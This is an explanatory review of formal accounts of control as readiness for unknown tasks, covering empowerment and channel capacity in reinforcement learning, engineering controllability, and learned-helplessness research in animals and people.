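# Control as Readiness for Diverse Tasks: Formal Accounts in Neuroscience and Reinforcement Learning and Their Link to Empowerment

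## The question: how much control does an agent have before it knows its task?

In neuroscience and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that studies how programs learn from reward), control can be defined as readiness, meaning how well an agent in a given state can expect to do on a task it is given only later. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. The definition is recent, but it combines older ideas from psychology, information theory and engineering, and much of the work on it tries to establish which of those ideas agree.

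A warehouse has four stores, A, B, C and D, and a parcel is equally likely to turn up in any of them. You must choose one of two rooms to wait in before you know which store it will be. Once you know, you get a single lift ride to reach it. In Room 1, the left lift always goes to A and the right lift always goes to B. In Room 2, the left lift goes to A or B with equal probability, and the right lift goes to C or D with equal probability. Which room gives you more control?

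The average success rate does not settle which room gives more control, because it does not distinguish a guarantee of success at some tasks from a chance at all of them. From Room 1, you always fetch the parcel if it is in A or B and never if it is in C or D. From Room 2, you take the lift that might stop at the right store, and you succeed half the time wherever the parcel is. Both rooms average one half. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, gave people choices of this kind, using virtual rooms in which a gold coin would later appear at a random spot. By their definition, people feel in control to the extent that they are prepared for rewards they do not yet know about.

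### Three things called control

The word "control" has at least two other uses, which are easily confused. One is success at a task the agent already knows. Mancinelli, Roiser and Dayan (2021), in *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, describe controllability as the extent to which the available actions lead to desired outcomes quickly and reliably enough, without using too many resources. Their example is a ride to a shop that is about to close. One bicycle handles well but is further away; the other is old and somewhat defective but closer. If the distances make the chance of arriving in time exactly equal, the two bicycles give the same control for this errand.

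A rider might still prefer the bicycle that is further away because pedalling it moves the rider forward more reliably. This preference concerns the causal effect of actions on outcomes, the other common meaning of "control". Mancinelli and colleagues call the overall chance of reaching the goal macroscopic control and the reliability of a single action microscopic control.

An agent can succeed without having any causal effect on the outcome. If we add a Room 3 to the warehouse, where both lifts always go to A, you succeed every time the parcel is in A, but your choice of lift makes no difference. Mancinelli and colleagues remark that an uncontrollable environment may be benign for a while, but that an agent needs control to respond well to new opportunities and threats. A causal effect can also be useless. A switch that reliably turns on a light in an empty building has a perfect causal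 effect but doesn't help achieve anything anyone wants.

Control here means readiness. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining many possible lives with and without one. Salge and colleagues attribute the preference to preparedness. They propose measuring preparedness by empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry into its future state.

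Readiness draws on both of the other senses. It is a kind of success, averaged over the tasks that might come, and it needs causal effect to be more than luck. From Room 3 the average success is one quarter, the same as if the agent were never told where the parcel was, because it can't act on that information. From Rooms 1 and 2 the average is one half, because there the agent can take a different ride depending on the announcement.

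### States, policies and values

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the warehouse, the states are places, the actions are lifts, and the left lift leads to A with probability 1 from Room 1 and 1/2 from Room 2.

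The name comes from a condition on what counts as a state. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the state should keep everything from the past that helps to predict future transitions and rewards. Suppose each store has a lift back to the room the agent came from. The next place then depends on that room, so the state has to include it, as in "in store A, having come from Room 1" rather than just "in store A".

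A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. Control engineers call it a controller, and they usually minimise costs where reinforcement learning maximises rewards. As Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, point out, this is the same problem with the sign changed. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

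$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ for the second, and so on, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets discounting as a fixed chance of $1-\gamma$ at every step that the agent enters a dead state with no further reward.

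For example, suppose parcels keep arriving at A, each worth a reward of 1. The agent starts in Room 1, takes the left lift, rides back, and repeats. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted rewards are 1 on the first step, 0.81 on the third, about 0.66 on the fifth, and so on, for a total of $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.26. From Room 2, the same policy reaches A on only half its rides, so the value is about 2.63.

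State occupancy is the share of discounted future time that a policy spends in each state. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, define it by a sum over future steps, which written out is

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[\, P_1(s) + \gamma P_2(s) + \gamma^2 P_3(s) + \cdots \,\right]$$

where $P_k(s)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ from its starting state is in $s$ after $k$ steps. Equivalently, stop the agent at a random moment, with a chance of $1-\gamma$ of stopping after each step, and ask where it is. The agent shuttling between Room 1 and A has an occupancy of 0.526 at A and 0.474 in the room. Dividing the first figure by $1-\gamma$ gives back the value of 5.26, because only A pays. Occupancy describes where behaviour leads, and it needs no reward function at all.

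Value requires a reward, which the waiting agent has not yet learned, so value cannot answer the waiting question by itself. The better room depends on that reward. If the parcels are moved to C, Room 1 is worth nothing, while Room 2, with the right lift, is still worth 2.63.

### Control counted in bits

Information theory gives a way to describe a room with no reward in view. The entropy of an uncertain quantity $X$ is $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, in bits. Two equally likely cases make 1 bit, four make 2 bits, and a certainty makes 0. The mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$ is the uncertainty about $S'$ minus what remains of it once one knows the action:

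$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

Suppose an agent in Room 2 takes each lift equally often. It ends up in each of the four stores with probability 1/4, so the entropy of its destination is 2 bits. If we know which lift it took, two equally likely stores remain, which leaves 1 bit of entropy. The difference, 1 bit, is the part of the outcome that the agent's choice determined, and the other bit is noise. In Room 1 there is less variety and no noise, and the agent's choice again determines 1 bit.

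The table gives the same arithmetic for Room 3 and for a Room 4, in which either lift may stop at any store.

| Room | Where the lifts go | Entropy of the destination | Entropy once the lift is known | Mutual information | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left to A, right to B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 2 | left to A or B, right to C or D | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 3 | both to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
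| 4 | both to any store | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 1/4 |

Rooms 3 and 4 are at nearly opposite extremes of predictability, but an agent has no influence over where it goes in either one. Control is therefore different from both variety of outcomes and predictability.

Mutual information and average success rise and fall together across these four rooms, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. How much a little unreliability reduces control depends a great deal on the measure. If the lifts in Room 1 swapped destinations one time in ten, the uncertainty that remains once the lift is known would rise from 0 to 0.47 bits. Mutual information would therefore fall by almost half, from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, while average success would fall only from 0.50 to 0.45.

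### Controllability in engineering

Engineers have long asked a related question, whether a system is controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, apply this definition to networks whose state $x$ follows $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)$, where the matrix $A$ holds the strengths of the links between nodes, $B$ marks the nodes that receive inputs, and $u$ is the input. A network passes the yes-or-no test for controllability in $T$ steps exactly when the matrix $[B,\ AB,\ \dots,\ A^{T-1}B]$ has full row rank, meaning that the inputs and their later effects together cover every direction in the state space.

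A network can pass the test and still be very hard to control in practice. In an example from Pasqualetti and colleagues, $n$ nodes form a chain, each node passes half its value on to the next, and the operator can push only the first. The chain passes the test. But a push halves $n-1$ times on its way to the last node, so bringing that node to 1 takes a push of $2^{n-1}$, and an energy (the square of the push) of $4^{n-1}$. With ten nodes, that energy is 262,144, compared with 1 for the first node. They therefore grade networks by the energy that the hardest target requires, and they also discuss using the average energy over random targets. For the ten-node chain and targets of length 1, the average is about 35,000. Using the average resembles measuring readiness, because it scores a system by how easily it could reach a target that nobody has picked yet.

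A similar test applies to decision processes with finitely many states. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, calls a process communicating if the right policy can take the agent from any state to any other in finite expected time. The diameter is the longest of these expected times over all pairs of states, using the fastest policy for each pair. The warehouse fails the test because an agent in Room 1 can never get to Room 2. With a corridor between the rooms, it would pass and have a diameter of five steps: one from store A back to Room 1, one along the corridor, and an average of three until a lift in Room 2 stops at C.

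But now the answer is yes for the whole building, so it is the same for both rooms. The diameter is graded, but it is also a single number for all the states together. An agent deciding where to wait needs a measure that can differ between states and that reflects how likely each destination is or how hard it is to reach.

### What the environment allows, what the agent has, what it believes

Outside engineering, controllability is usually a matter of degree and means the most control that a state of an environment allows any agent. Room 1 allows an average success of one half. An agent that picks a lift at random because it never learned where each one goes gets one quarter, as does an agent that knows the lifts perfectly but always takes the left one, whatever the announcement. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning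 via Control-Maximization*, distinguish this maximum mathematically from an agent's own degree of control, which learning can raise only up to that maximum. Ji and colleagues make the same distinction for information. Potential empowerment is the information an agent could send into the future from a state, and effective empowerment is the information that a given set of its behaviours does send.

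An agent that calculates its own empowerment has to use its own model of the world, so the result is an approximation that errors in the model can skew, as Salge and colleagues note. Someone in Room 1 who wrongly thinks the right lift is out of order would rate the room at one quarter. They would never take that lift, so they would get one quarter and have no chance to discover their mistake.

Psychologists call such beliefs perceived control, which *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) defines broadly as belief in one's ability to control situations or events. Mancinelli and colleagues observe that people who blame a failure on luck or outside forces may rationally conclude that changing their behaviour would not help. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2022), high levels of stress, anxiety and depression often lead people to believe that their actions make no difference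 even when they do.

People's beliefs about their control still match their actual control fairly well. Fielder and colleagues (2025) predicted people's ratings of their own control from the task's settings, and the median correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.54 in one study and 0.69 in another. These correlations leave plenty of room for differences between people that the task does not explain. Felt control was also related to stress over and above how difficult people thought the task was, so it was not simply a measure of ease. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz set aside the problem of mistaken belief. They assume that agents know, or believe they know, how the environment responds to their actions, and ask how ready such an agent should feel.

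## Empowerment: control as information sent into the future

The bits in the warehouse table are calculated for an agent that takes each lift equally often. In Room 1, an agent that takes the left lift nine times in ten sends 0.47 bits into its next state instead of 1, and an agent that always takes it sends none, although the lifts work equally well for all of them. A measure of what the room allows can't depend on what one agent does there. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment, which removes this dependence by taking the highest figure that any way of choosing actions could produce.

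### The capacity of a channel

Their agent takes $K$ actions in a row and then reads its sensor once. Empowerment in the starting state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_K(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_K)} I(A_1,\dots,A_K;\; S_K \mid s)$$

where $A_1$ to $A_K$ are the actions and $S_K$ is the sensor reading after the last of them. The maximum runs over every way of assigning probabilities to the possible action sequences.

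Communication engineers call this quantity channel capacity. A channel is anything that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ with probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, such as a telephone line with static. Its capacity is the most information the output can contain about the input when the sender uses the inputs in the best proportions. In empowerment, the agent is both sender and receiver, since it sends by acting and receives by sensing what happened. Klyubin and colleagues prefer capacity to mutual information partly because mutual information is the same in both directions and so can't separate cause from effect. Capacity, by contrast, presupposes full control over the input.

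Finding the best proportions usually takes a computer. The standard method is an iterative algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto published in 1972. It starts by giving every action the same probability. For each action $a$ it then computes how far the outcomes of that action depart from the outcomes of the current mixture:

$$D(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$$

The algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by $2^{D(a)}$, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeats. This shifts probability from actions that duplicate others to actions with distinctive outcomes. The average of $D(a)$ over the mixture rises towards the capacity, and the algorithm stops when the average no longer changes noticeably.

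Suppose the right lift in Room 1 develops a fault and goes to A half the time. If both lifts are chosen with equal probability, $D$ is 0.415 bits for the left lift and 0.208 bits for the right, and the average is 0.311 bits. One round lowers the probability of the right lift from 0.5 to 0.464, the next lowers it to 0.441, and later rounds converge to 0.4. At that probability, both lifts have the same $D$, 0.322 bits, which is the capacity.

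The gain over equal probabilities is tiny here, but it can be large. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks among them evenly, its choice carries only about 0.08 bits, which makes the state look almost uncontrollable. In one round, the algorithm gives half the probability to the last action and splits the other half among the 99 duplicates. The choice then carries 1 bit, which is correct for an agent that can choose between two states.

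### With and without noise

If every action has only one possible outcome, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the next state, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the next state. That entropy is largest when the agent reaches every possible next state equally often. Empowerment is then $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of states the agent can reach.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with an agent on an infinite square grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In $K$ steps it can reach $2K^2 + 2K + 1$ cells, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step (5 cells) and 5.93 bits for five (61 cells). They then added a box. If the box can't move, it blocks some routes, and five-step empowerment near it falls slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits (58 cells). If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment near the box rises to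 as much as 7.79 bits. The agent can still reach only 61 cells, but it can produce about 221 different combinations of its own position and the box's.

Noise makes the counting fractional. Take two actions, one aimed at A and the other at B, each of which hits its target 80% of the time and otherwise lands on the other's. By symmetry the best proportions are half and half, so the destination has an entropy of 1 bit. Once one knows the action, the uncertainty left is that of an 80/20 gamble:

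$$\mathcal{E} = 1 - \left[\,0.8\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.8} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2}\,\right] = 1 - 0.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Without noise, the same two actions would carry 1 bit. In *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, Capdepuy (2010) calculated that they carry about 0.19 bits at 75% accuracy. At 50% accuracy, they carry zero bits.

As with the lifts that sometimes swapped destinations, noise reduces empowerment far more than it reduces the success rate. At 80% accuracy, the agent still fetches 80% of the parcels that turn up in A or B. Empowerment also depends on the kind of error. If a failed ride left the agent in the room instead of taking it to the wrong store, its success rate on a single ride would still be 80%, but its empowerment would be 0.8 bits, because arriving at A would prove that it had aimed for A.

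### From bits to preparedness to fitness

Salge and colleagues hypothesize that preparedness, which they measure as empowerment, is a proxy for fitness, meaning the prospects of surviving and reproducing. This would explain why an animal that needs food and shelter should care about a quantity measured in bits. They say that neither their own work nor the rest of the literature settles whether the hypothesis is true.

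An animal can't work out how each action will affect its lifetime number of offspring, and natural selection gives feedback too rarely to tune a separate response to every situation, so animals rely on proxies. A burnt animal, for example, pulls away because it feels pain, without estimating its risk of death. A sense of how much it can do from its current situation would be another such proxy, and a very general one, since the calculation has the same form for any body and any surroundings. Klyubin and colleagues sum up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Their examples of things worth having whatever one wants later include money, high status in a group of chimpanzees, and mobility in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player.

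Salge and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, from a strong form, in which organisms actually compute it. They propose only the weak form for biology. They also suggest that evolution tends to increase the empowerment of bodies, because a sensor wastes energy if it registers nothing the animal can affect. One could test this by evolving simulated organisms for some other purpose and checking whether their empowerment increases.

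The case for linking empowerment to readiness for diverse tasks is strongest when empowerment is zero. Capdepuy observes that if actions make no difference to what an agent senses, no policy does better than any other at any task, and a brain would use resources without any benefit. But he allows that an agent can sometimes do well without control, as a bacterium surrounded by sugar does.

The claim that more bits mean better preparation is much stronger than the claim that some control is necessary. Empowerment counts every distinguishable state equally, whether or not a task will ever require it. The agent beside the pushable box has almost two bits more than an agent in the open, but those bits don't help if nobody will ever want the box moved. Salge and colleagues concede that an artificial agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out the state its designer wants if that state is not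 highly empowered. Whether the hypothesis holds must therefore depend on which tasks are likely, and proofs for particular cases came only later.

### How far ahead, and what the agent can sense

Applying the definition requires choosing a horizon $K$. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment throughout a maze of 100 cells for several horizons. With one step, only the adjacent walls matter, and as Salge and colleagues note, an agent locked in a small room can score as high as one in an open field. With ten steps, empowerment is high in central places and tends to fall as the average distance to the rest of the maze rises. With 100 steps, the agent could get from any cell to any other, so empowerment would be $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and wouldn't help an agent choose where to wait. A short horizon, however, leaves out anything the agent can't reach in time. On the grid with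 the box, five-step empowerment doesn't change until the agent comes within five cells of the box.

The choice of sensor matters just as much. When Klyubin and colleagues let the agent push the box but not see it, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. Empowerment would also be the same in every state if the sensor recorded every past action, because each sequence of actions would produce a different reading. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful and all-knowing agent finds no place better than any other.

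Something similar happens when positions and speeds are real numbers, because slightly different pushes lead to slightly different states, and a perfect sensor would tell them all apart. Jung and colleagues had to add random noise to their simulations to prevent this. The amount of noise determines how different two outcomes must be to count as distinct, and they found suitable amounts by trial and error.

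### Fixed sequences and policies that react

In the original definition, the agent commits to all $K$ actions before it starts, which is called open-loop control. Under closed-loop control, the agent can choose later actions based on what it observes. Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop control to make little difference in most settings but to require much more computation.

But it can be all of the agent's control. Suppose a moving walkway carries the agent at random to one of two landings. From the north landing, the left lift goes to A and the right lift to B; from the south landing, the destinations are swapped. An agent that must choose its lift before it sees the landing is equally likely to end up in A or B whatever it chooses, so it has 0 bits of empowerment. An agent that looks first can go to either store at will, so it has 1 bit.

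Feedback also complicates the bookkeeping. Imagine a lamp that goes on and off at random and an agent that always presses the button matching the lamp's last state. Its actions reveal a good deal about the lamp, so the mutual information between the two histories is high, but the agent controls nothing. Capdepuy therefore replaced mutual information with directed information, a quantity that Massey had introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback:

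$$I(A_{1:K} \to O_{1:K}) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Here $A_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ actions and $O_i$ for the $i$-th observation. Each term measures how much the actions so far improve the prediction of the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations provide. For the button-presser, every term is zero.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations, so it can measure how much an agent's actions on Monday influence what it observes on Thursday. The paper presents the definitions of Klyubin and Capdepuy as special cases. All the definitions agree for a single action, but over several steps the new one matches the original less closely, because directed information takes account of what the agent sees on the way. In the walkway example, an agent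 that picks its lift in advance at random could get to a named store at most half the time. Directed information still gives this agent 1 bit, because anyone who knows the landing can tell from the store which lift the agent took.

Abel and colleagues also measure influence in the other direction with plasticity, the information that observations carry into an agent's later actions. Because agent and environment exchange signals, the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. They prove that the agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same pair of time windows are jointly bounded, so the agent can't maximise both at once.

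Their illustration is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the lamp flickers at random, so the mouse receives the most new information. At the other end, the lever fully controls the lamp, so the lamp never surprises the mouse. An agent waiting for a task needs plasticity to respond when the task is announced and empowerment to carry it out. The ceiling doesn't rule this out, because the agent needs them at different times.

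### Potential and effective empowerment

Channel capacity is potential empowerment. Capdepuy stressed that it leaves out the agent's actual controller, on which effective empowerment depends. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) defines potential empowerment as the highest effective empowerment achievable from a given starting state, so the effective empowerment of any particular set of behaviours, including learned skills, is a lower bound on the state's potential empowerment.

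With the two actions that are 80% accurate, potential empowerment is 0.28 bits. An agent that aims at A nine times in ten has an effective empowerment of 0.10 bits, and one that always aims at A has none.

Low effective empowerment isn't necessarily a failing. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, borrow Polani's example of a footballer who could kick the ball almost anywhere but, in front of an open goal, wants only to score. The player still has the same options but is likely to use fewer of them. For the same reason, an agent that knows its task and always performs it in the same way sends almost no information. Effective empowerment approaches potential empowerment only if the agent has reason to do different things on different occasions, as when parcels turn up in A and B equally often.

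### What is true and what the agent believes

Wilson and colleagues call empowerment objective if its calculation uses the world's actual probabilities, and subjective if it uses those in the agent's own model. Someone who believes the 80% lifts never fail has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit in the room, but an objective empowerment of only 0.28 bits.

Not knowing its current state can lower an agent's empowerment. Capdepuy gives the example of an agent on a line of three positions that can step left, step right or stay. At either end, its empowerment is 1 bit, because one of the steps runs into the wall. If it doesn't know which end it is at, it can't predict what its actions will do, and its empowerment drops to 0.58 bits. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, correct information about the current state never lowers empowerment on average. A false belief, by contrast, can make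 the agent overestimate or underestimate its empowerment.

Wilson and colleagues used a small maze to show how an agent can gain control by getting information. One arm of the maze contains cheese and the other a shock, placed at random, and a cue elsewhere shows which arm has which. Once the agent enters an arm, it has to stay.

Before the agent has seen the cue, going left or right leads to cheese or shock with equal probability, so the two actions count as one option. Going to the cue is a second option, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent enters an arm straight away, its empowerment drops to 0 bits. If it consults the cue first, all three actions have different and predictable results, and its empowerment rises to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. An onlooker who could see the cheese would have calculated the agent's empowerment as 1.58 bits from the start.

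Ideally, we would know how much the agent can do given both its mistakes and its preferences. Wilson and colleagues call this true empowerment, and say they have no workable definition of it.

### Balancing a pole without a reward

Early work on empowerment tried to show that maximising it leads to sensible behaviour without any reward. By 2008, Klyubin and colleagues had balanced a simulated pole this way, using a coarse grid of states and known dynamics. Jung and colleagues extended the method to continuous states.

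One of the systems Jung and colleagues tested was a pendulum hanging from a motor too weak to lift it in one go. At each step the program computed three-step empowerment for the state that each available push would lead to, and chose the push with the highest value. The pendulum swung back and forth until it had enough energy, rose to the upright position and stayed there. Its path was close to the one they computed for an optimal controller with the explicit goal of getting the pendulum upright.

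The upright position has high empowerment because a slight push can send the pole either way, as Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. When the pole hangs down, every push works against gravity, and the pole can reach a smaller range of states.

The same rule kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions. It also brought a two-link gymnast into a handstand, although Jung and colleagues included a ready-made balancing action among the choices. They chose tasks that suit the method, because success means avoiding states where the agent's actions no longer matter. A bicycle on its side, for example, has zero empowerment. The experiments therefore support the idea that empowerment helps an agent avoid such states, but they provide little evidence about whether it prepares the agent for a variety of later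 goals.

### The cost of computing it

The main practical obstacle is the number of action sequences. With five actions, there are 125 sequences of three steps and nearly 10 million of ten. In the method of Jung and colleagues, the work in each round of the algorithm grows with the square of the number of sequences, so going from three steps to ten multiplies the work by about 6 billion. The program also has to repeat the calculation for every state it considers.

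Researchers have looked for several ways round this. Salge and colleagues describe a method that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from their end points. Tiomkin and colleagues assume instead that the agent's pushes and the noise are small. Close to the path that the system would follow by itself, the effect of a series of pushes is then roughly linear, and the channel becomes one for which engineers have an efficient solution:

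$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\left(1 + \rho_i \sigma_i\right)$$

Each $\rho_i$ measures how strongly the later state responds to one kind of push, and $\sigma_i$ is the share of the total effort $P$ that goes into pushes of that kind. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The best plan is to put most of the effort where the response is strongest. A controller based on this formula also balances pendulums without a reward, but the approximation applies only to weak pushes. Tiomkin and colleagues note that no efficient method is known for systems in general.

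Ji and colleagues observe that most earlier studies of empowerment used settings small enough to list every state in a table. Their method avoids enumerating action sequences by having the agent learn a set of skills and seek out states from which it can carry out many of them.

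## How neuroscience has measured controllability

Experiments on control in animals are much older than empowerment. In the 1960s, two students at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that dogs given 64 trials of a tone followed by a shock could not later learn to escape shock in a shuttlebox, a cage with a low hurdle across the middle. Other dogs easily learned to jump over the hurdle. According to *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023), Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, also graduate students in that laboratory, suspected that the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help.

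### Escapable and inescapable shock

Seligman and Maier tested this with three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group had a partner in the first, and its shocks began and ended when its partner's did, whatever it did. The third group received no shocks. Only the dogs with inescapable shocks later failed to learn to escape in the shuttlebox. The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the shocks alone couldn't explain the failure, which became known as learned helplessness. In another experiment, dogs that had escapable shocks first and inescapable ones afterwards still learned to escape. Seligman and Maier called this immunization.

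Their explanation rests on a comparison of two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act})$$

An animal has control over an outcome if this difference, the contingency, is nonzero for at least one act. Suppose a shock ends within a second 30% of the time when the dog barks and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Barking will often coincide with relief, but the contingency is zero. According to the original theory, the dog learns that the contingency is zero for everything it can do, and it expects the same in the next cage. It therefore tries less, and when something works, it is slower to learn the connection.

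*Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan, 2016) models this generalisation with two quantities. The first is the controllability of the present situation, calculated as the difference in value between the best and worst actions. The second is a general belief about control, which moves a little towards the first quantity after every trial. If it moves by a tenth of the gap each time, 20 trials without any control lower it from 1 to 0.12, and the animal starts with that low belief in a new cage. The paper also mentions a rival explanation, that uncontrollable shocks make animals freeze more and freezing interferes with jumping.

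### Control as the thing learned

The original theory had trouble explaining why the effect of inescapable shock wears off in two or three days. Baratta and colleagues now hold almost the opposite view, in which the animal learns that it has control, and helplessness follows when it doesn't learn this. On their account, a long series of shocks produces passivity and fear by itself, because it strongly activates cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small part of the brainstem that sends serotonin to many other regions. These cells stay oversensitive for about as long as the effect lasts. If the animal can stop the shocks, its medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, detects this and inhibits the dorsal raphe.

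Most of the evidence comes from male rats that can stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. When researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex during escapable shocks, the rats learned to turn the wheel at the usual speed, but later did as badly on a shuttlebox escape test as rats that had had no control. When researchers activated the same region during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped well, even though they had had no control over the shocks. The rats were therefore protected by registering control, which is distinct from having it.

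The protection extends beyond the original task. Rats that had experienced escapable shock didn't show the usual effects of defeat by another rat a week later, even though the defeat took place on a different floor with different experimenters. In another experiment, the protection lasted 56 days, from adolescence into adulthood. Turning a wheel doesn't help against an aggressive rat, so the animals must have retained something more general than that response. But control doesn't prevent every effect of shock. Escapable shocks reduce a rat's preference for sugar water and its daily running as much as inescapable ones do.

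Control does not protect female rats either, although they learn to turn the wheel just as well as males. Baratta and colleagues trace this to the females' greater reliance on the brain system for habits, which links a cue to a response regardless of the outcome. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex shifted the females towards goal-directed learning, and control then protected them too. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, suggest that therapists could treat depression by teaching people a sense of control. If people resemble rats in this respect, practising a successful response may not be enough, because patients would also have to notice that the response is what works.

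### Control as a prior belief

Whether an animal should try to influence what happens in a new cage depends on what it expects of cages in general. Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan formalized this idea in *A Bayesian formulation of behavioral control* (2009). They treat a sense of control as a prior belief, meaning what an agent assumes about an environment before experiencing it.

They divide control into three components because no single property captures it. The first is reliability, which means that repeating an action should produce the same outcome, so the entropy of the outcome given the action should be low. The second is that different actions should lead to different outcomes. In Room 3 of the warehouse, both lifts always go to A, so the outcomes are perfectly reliable but the agent has no control. The third is the fraction of the available reward that the agent can reliably obtain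 through its own actions, because an agent could meet the first two conditions and still be unable to get what it wants.

Mancinelli and colleagues built a videogame in which such components vary separately. The 35 players had 14 seconds to drive a vehicle to a goal. The vehicle moved in the chosen direction with some probability and otherwise in a random direction. The game allowed at most four moves per second in some blocks and eight in others. A player who failed had to work out whether the distance, the vehicle or their own effort had caused the failure. Players who strongly believed that outcomes depend on their own actions were quicker to learn from failure that the distant, more rewarding goals were out of reach.

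Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, kept only reliability, to make the mathematics manageable, and used it to show why someone who expects little control shouldn't explore. Their example is a choice between slot machines. If a machine has been played $N$ times and has paid $r$ points on $N_r$ of them, the player expects it to pay $r$ next time with probability

$$P(r) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + N}\,B(r) + \frac{N_r}{\alpha + N}$$

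where $B(r)$ is the player's expectation for an untried machine, with every payout equally likely. The number $\alpha$ expresses the belief about control. If it is near 0, the player expects a machine to go on paying what it has paid so far. If it is very large, past payouts tell the player almost nothing about the next.

Suppose machines give from 1 to 5 points, and a familiar machine has given 2 points twice and 4 points three times, an average of 3.2. An untried machine is expected to give 3 on average. If the player has one turn left, the familiar machine is better. With two turns left, the better choice depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is near 0, the player can try the new machine, stay with it if it gives 4 or 5, and otherwise go back. The expected total is 6.72 points, compared with 6.40 for starting with the familiar machine. If $\alpha$ is 10, even a score of 5 raises the new machine's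 expected next score only to 3.18, so finding a high-scoring machine helps little. The expected total is then 6.09 points for trying the new machine and 6.14 for starting with the familiar one.

A dog that expects little control is in the same position, since an escape route that worked once might not work again. Lieder, Goodman and Huys, in *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, extend the argument to thinking. The less control people believe they have, the less mental effort a plan is worth.

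Huys and colleagues tested the model on 17 healthy people and 15 patients with major depression, who visited 100 rooms of an imaginary casino and made eight choices in each. The machines were very noisy in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest, so everyone experienced low control before high control. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire behaved as if they expected less control, mainly in the second half, when control had become available. Expected control and sensitivity to reward together correctly classified 83% of the participants as patients or healthy, but that figure is very uncertain with only 32 people. For ethical reasons, only the healthy participants played for money, which could account for some of the difference in how the two groups responded to rewards.

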